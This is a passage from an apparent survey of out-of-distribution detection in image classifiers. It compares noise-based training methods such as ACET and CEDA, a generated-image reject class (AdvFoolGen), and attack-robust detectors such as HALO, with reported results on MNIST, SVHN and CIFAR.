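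Galloway and colleagues also tested a much larger network trained on photographs altered to fool it. At every attack strength, its top class led the second by more than twice as much as the small network's did. They cite earlier work in which repeated alterations brought the large network to maximum confidence on images that still looked like uniform noise. Resistance to altered photographs evidently does not extend to altered noise, so the search for failures must also cover the area around noise images.

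### Training on the worst noise nearby

ACET, the method of Hein and colleagues, does this. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k}\,\log y_k(u)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the $N$ known images. In the second term, $Z$ is a random noise image, and the search covers every image $u$ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in $Z$. This term reaches its minimum, $-\log K$, when the classifier gives all $K$ real classes equal probability, so ACET trains the classifier towards a uniform prediction on these images and has no noise class. CEDA leaves out the search and uses $Z$ itself.

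In Hein and colleagues' experiments, half of each batch was noise and ε was 0.3. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing pixel values from a uniform distribution. They then blurred all the noise images and stretched their contrast to give them some of the coarse structure of real pictures. During training, the search took 40 steps per noise image, which makes training far slower than with CEDA. To test the networks, they ran the search for 200 steps on new noise images.

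| Known images | Clean test error (%): ordinary | CEDA | ACET | AUROC on optimised noise (%): ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 3.53 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87 | 8.87 | 8.44 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97 | 32.74 | 32.24 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |

CEDA and ACET both had an AUROC of 100% on unoptimised noise for all four datasets, so a fixed test set would have shown no difference between them. After the optimiser altered the noise, three of the four CEDA networks were nearly always more confident on the noise than on real photographs, while ACET still separated the two almost perfectly. The clean test error changed by less than a percentage point throughout.

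On MNIST, training on ordinary noise was already enough in Hein and colleagues' test, but the MNIST networks of Nguyen and colleagues were still fooled after fourteen retrainings. This is at least partly because the searches differed. Hein and colleagues' optimiser could change each pixel of a blurred noise image by at most 0.3, and the results had no digit-like structure, whereas the evolutionary search used by Nguyen and colleagues could produce bars and strokes. So ACET's near-perfect scores hold for images close to one kind of noise, with the same per-pixel limit in training and testing, and don't show that a freer search would fail.

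Hein and colleagues had already found gaps when they tested networks on uniform noise images that were scaled up and clipped. The ACET network for CIFAR-10 had more than 95% confidence on only 3.4% of these images, but the SVHN network did on 50.2%. The median scaling factor for SVHN was 49.8, which sets about 98% of the values in a uniform noise image to the maximum, so the network was evidently confident about many images that were almost entirely white.

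ACET helped only partly against known photographs altered to cause errors. With confidence as the score, the AUROC for distinguishing unaltered from altered photographs rose from 0.4% to 77.8% on SVHN, but reached only 51.2% on CIFAR-10, which is about chance, and 26.7% on CIFAR-100.

Noise training improved the detection of some real, unoptimised unknown images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 78.3% of house numbers after ordinary training, 14.6% after CEDA and 11.8% after ACET. For photographs of classrooms the three rates were 66.7%, 68.0% and 67.7%, and two other collections of photographs showed equally little change. The SVHN classifier improved on every collection. With ACET, for example, the share of classrooms it accepted fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. These gains are larger than the poor results with plain Gaussian noise as outliers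 would suggest, possibly because the training noise was blurred and house numbers are also smooth, simple images.

### Generated images that keep traces of an object

*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020) presents an attack and tests a reject class trained on the attack images, which are not pure noise. A generator network takes a CIFAR-10 photograph and a layer of weak noise and produces a visibly distorted picture that keeps some of the original's colours and shapes. Ding and colleagues retrained a classifier on 5,000 of these pictures, labelled in three ways. When they kept the original labels, or added a new class for the distorted pictures of each original class, the network labelled about 25% of new generated pictures correctly. When they put all the distorted pictures in a single eleventh class, it labelled about 95% correctly.

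Even so, in the attack test the network still put between 27.3% and 58.1% of the generated pictures outside the eleventh class. Ding and colleagues explain that a generator produces different distortions at different stages of its training, so a classifier that has learned the pictures from one stage can fail on those from another. The 95% figure presumably comes from pictures like those in the training set. Before retraining, 68.5% to 78.4% of the pictures had fooled the network, but that range is not comparable with the later one. The earlier count included only pictures given a different label from the original photograph's, while the later count treated every picture outside the eleventh class as a success for the attacker, even a distorted horse that the network still called "horse".

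The extra class also lowered accuracy on real photographs from 92.42% to 88.05%. Ding and colleagues call this a slight decrease, but it raises the clean test error by more than half, from 7.6% to 12.0%. Adding more generated pictures from different stages is the obvious way to close the gap, but it lowered accuracy on real photographs further, by an amount they did not report. Nguyen and colleagues saw no such loss with patterned images, and Hein and colleagues saw hardly any with noise. Ding's classifier probably lost accuracy because a distorted horse in the reject class is easy to confuse with real horses. A photograph under heavy noise would cause the same problem.

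### Attacks on known and unknown images

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) tests both attacks that make a detector accept an unknown image and attacks that make it refuse a known one. The second kind matters for any classifier with a noise class, because an attacker who can alter a valid photograph so that it is assigned to that class can stop the classifier from answering. Neither ACET nor ATOM protects against this. ACET searches only around noise, and ATOM trains its reject class on outliers that an optimiser has moved towards the boundary.

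Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that every method that makes classification more accurate under attack also considerably lowers accuracy on clean images. ACET largely avoids this loss because it doesn't alter the known images during training, but for the same reason it cannot protect them from attack. HALO trains against attacks on both known images and outliers, and adds a term meant to limit the loss of clean performance. Compared with the next best method, it raised the average AUROC by 3.15 points without an attack, 6.79 with attacks on unknown images, 8.99 with attacks on known images and 5.44 with attacks on both.

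*RODEO* (2025) also tests detectors with and without attacks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as known data, and reports a large lead over earlier methods under several strong attacks. These papers provide better tests than the 2014 ones, but they are not evidence for noise classes. The four methods in HALO's main comparison rely on attacked known images, attacked outliers or a separate detector, and none trains an extra class on noise images.
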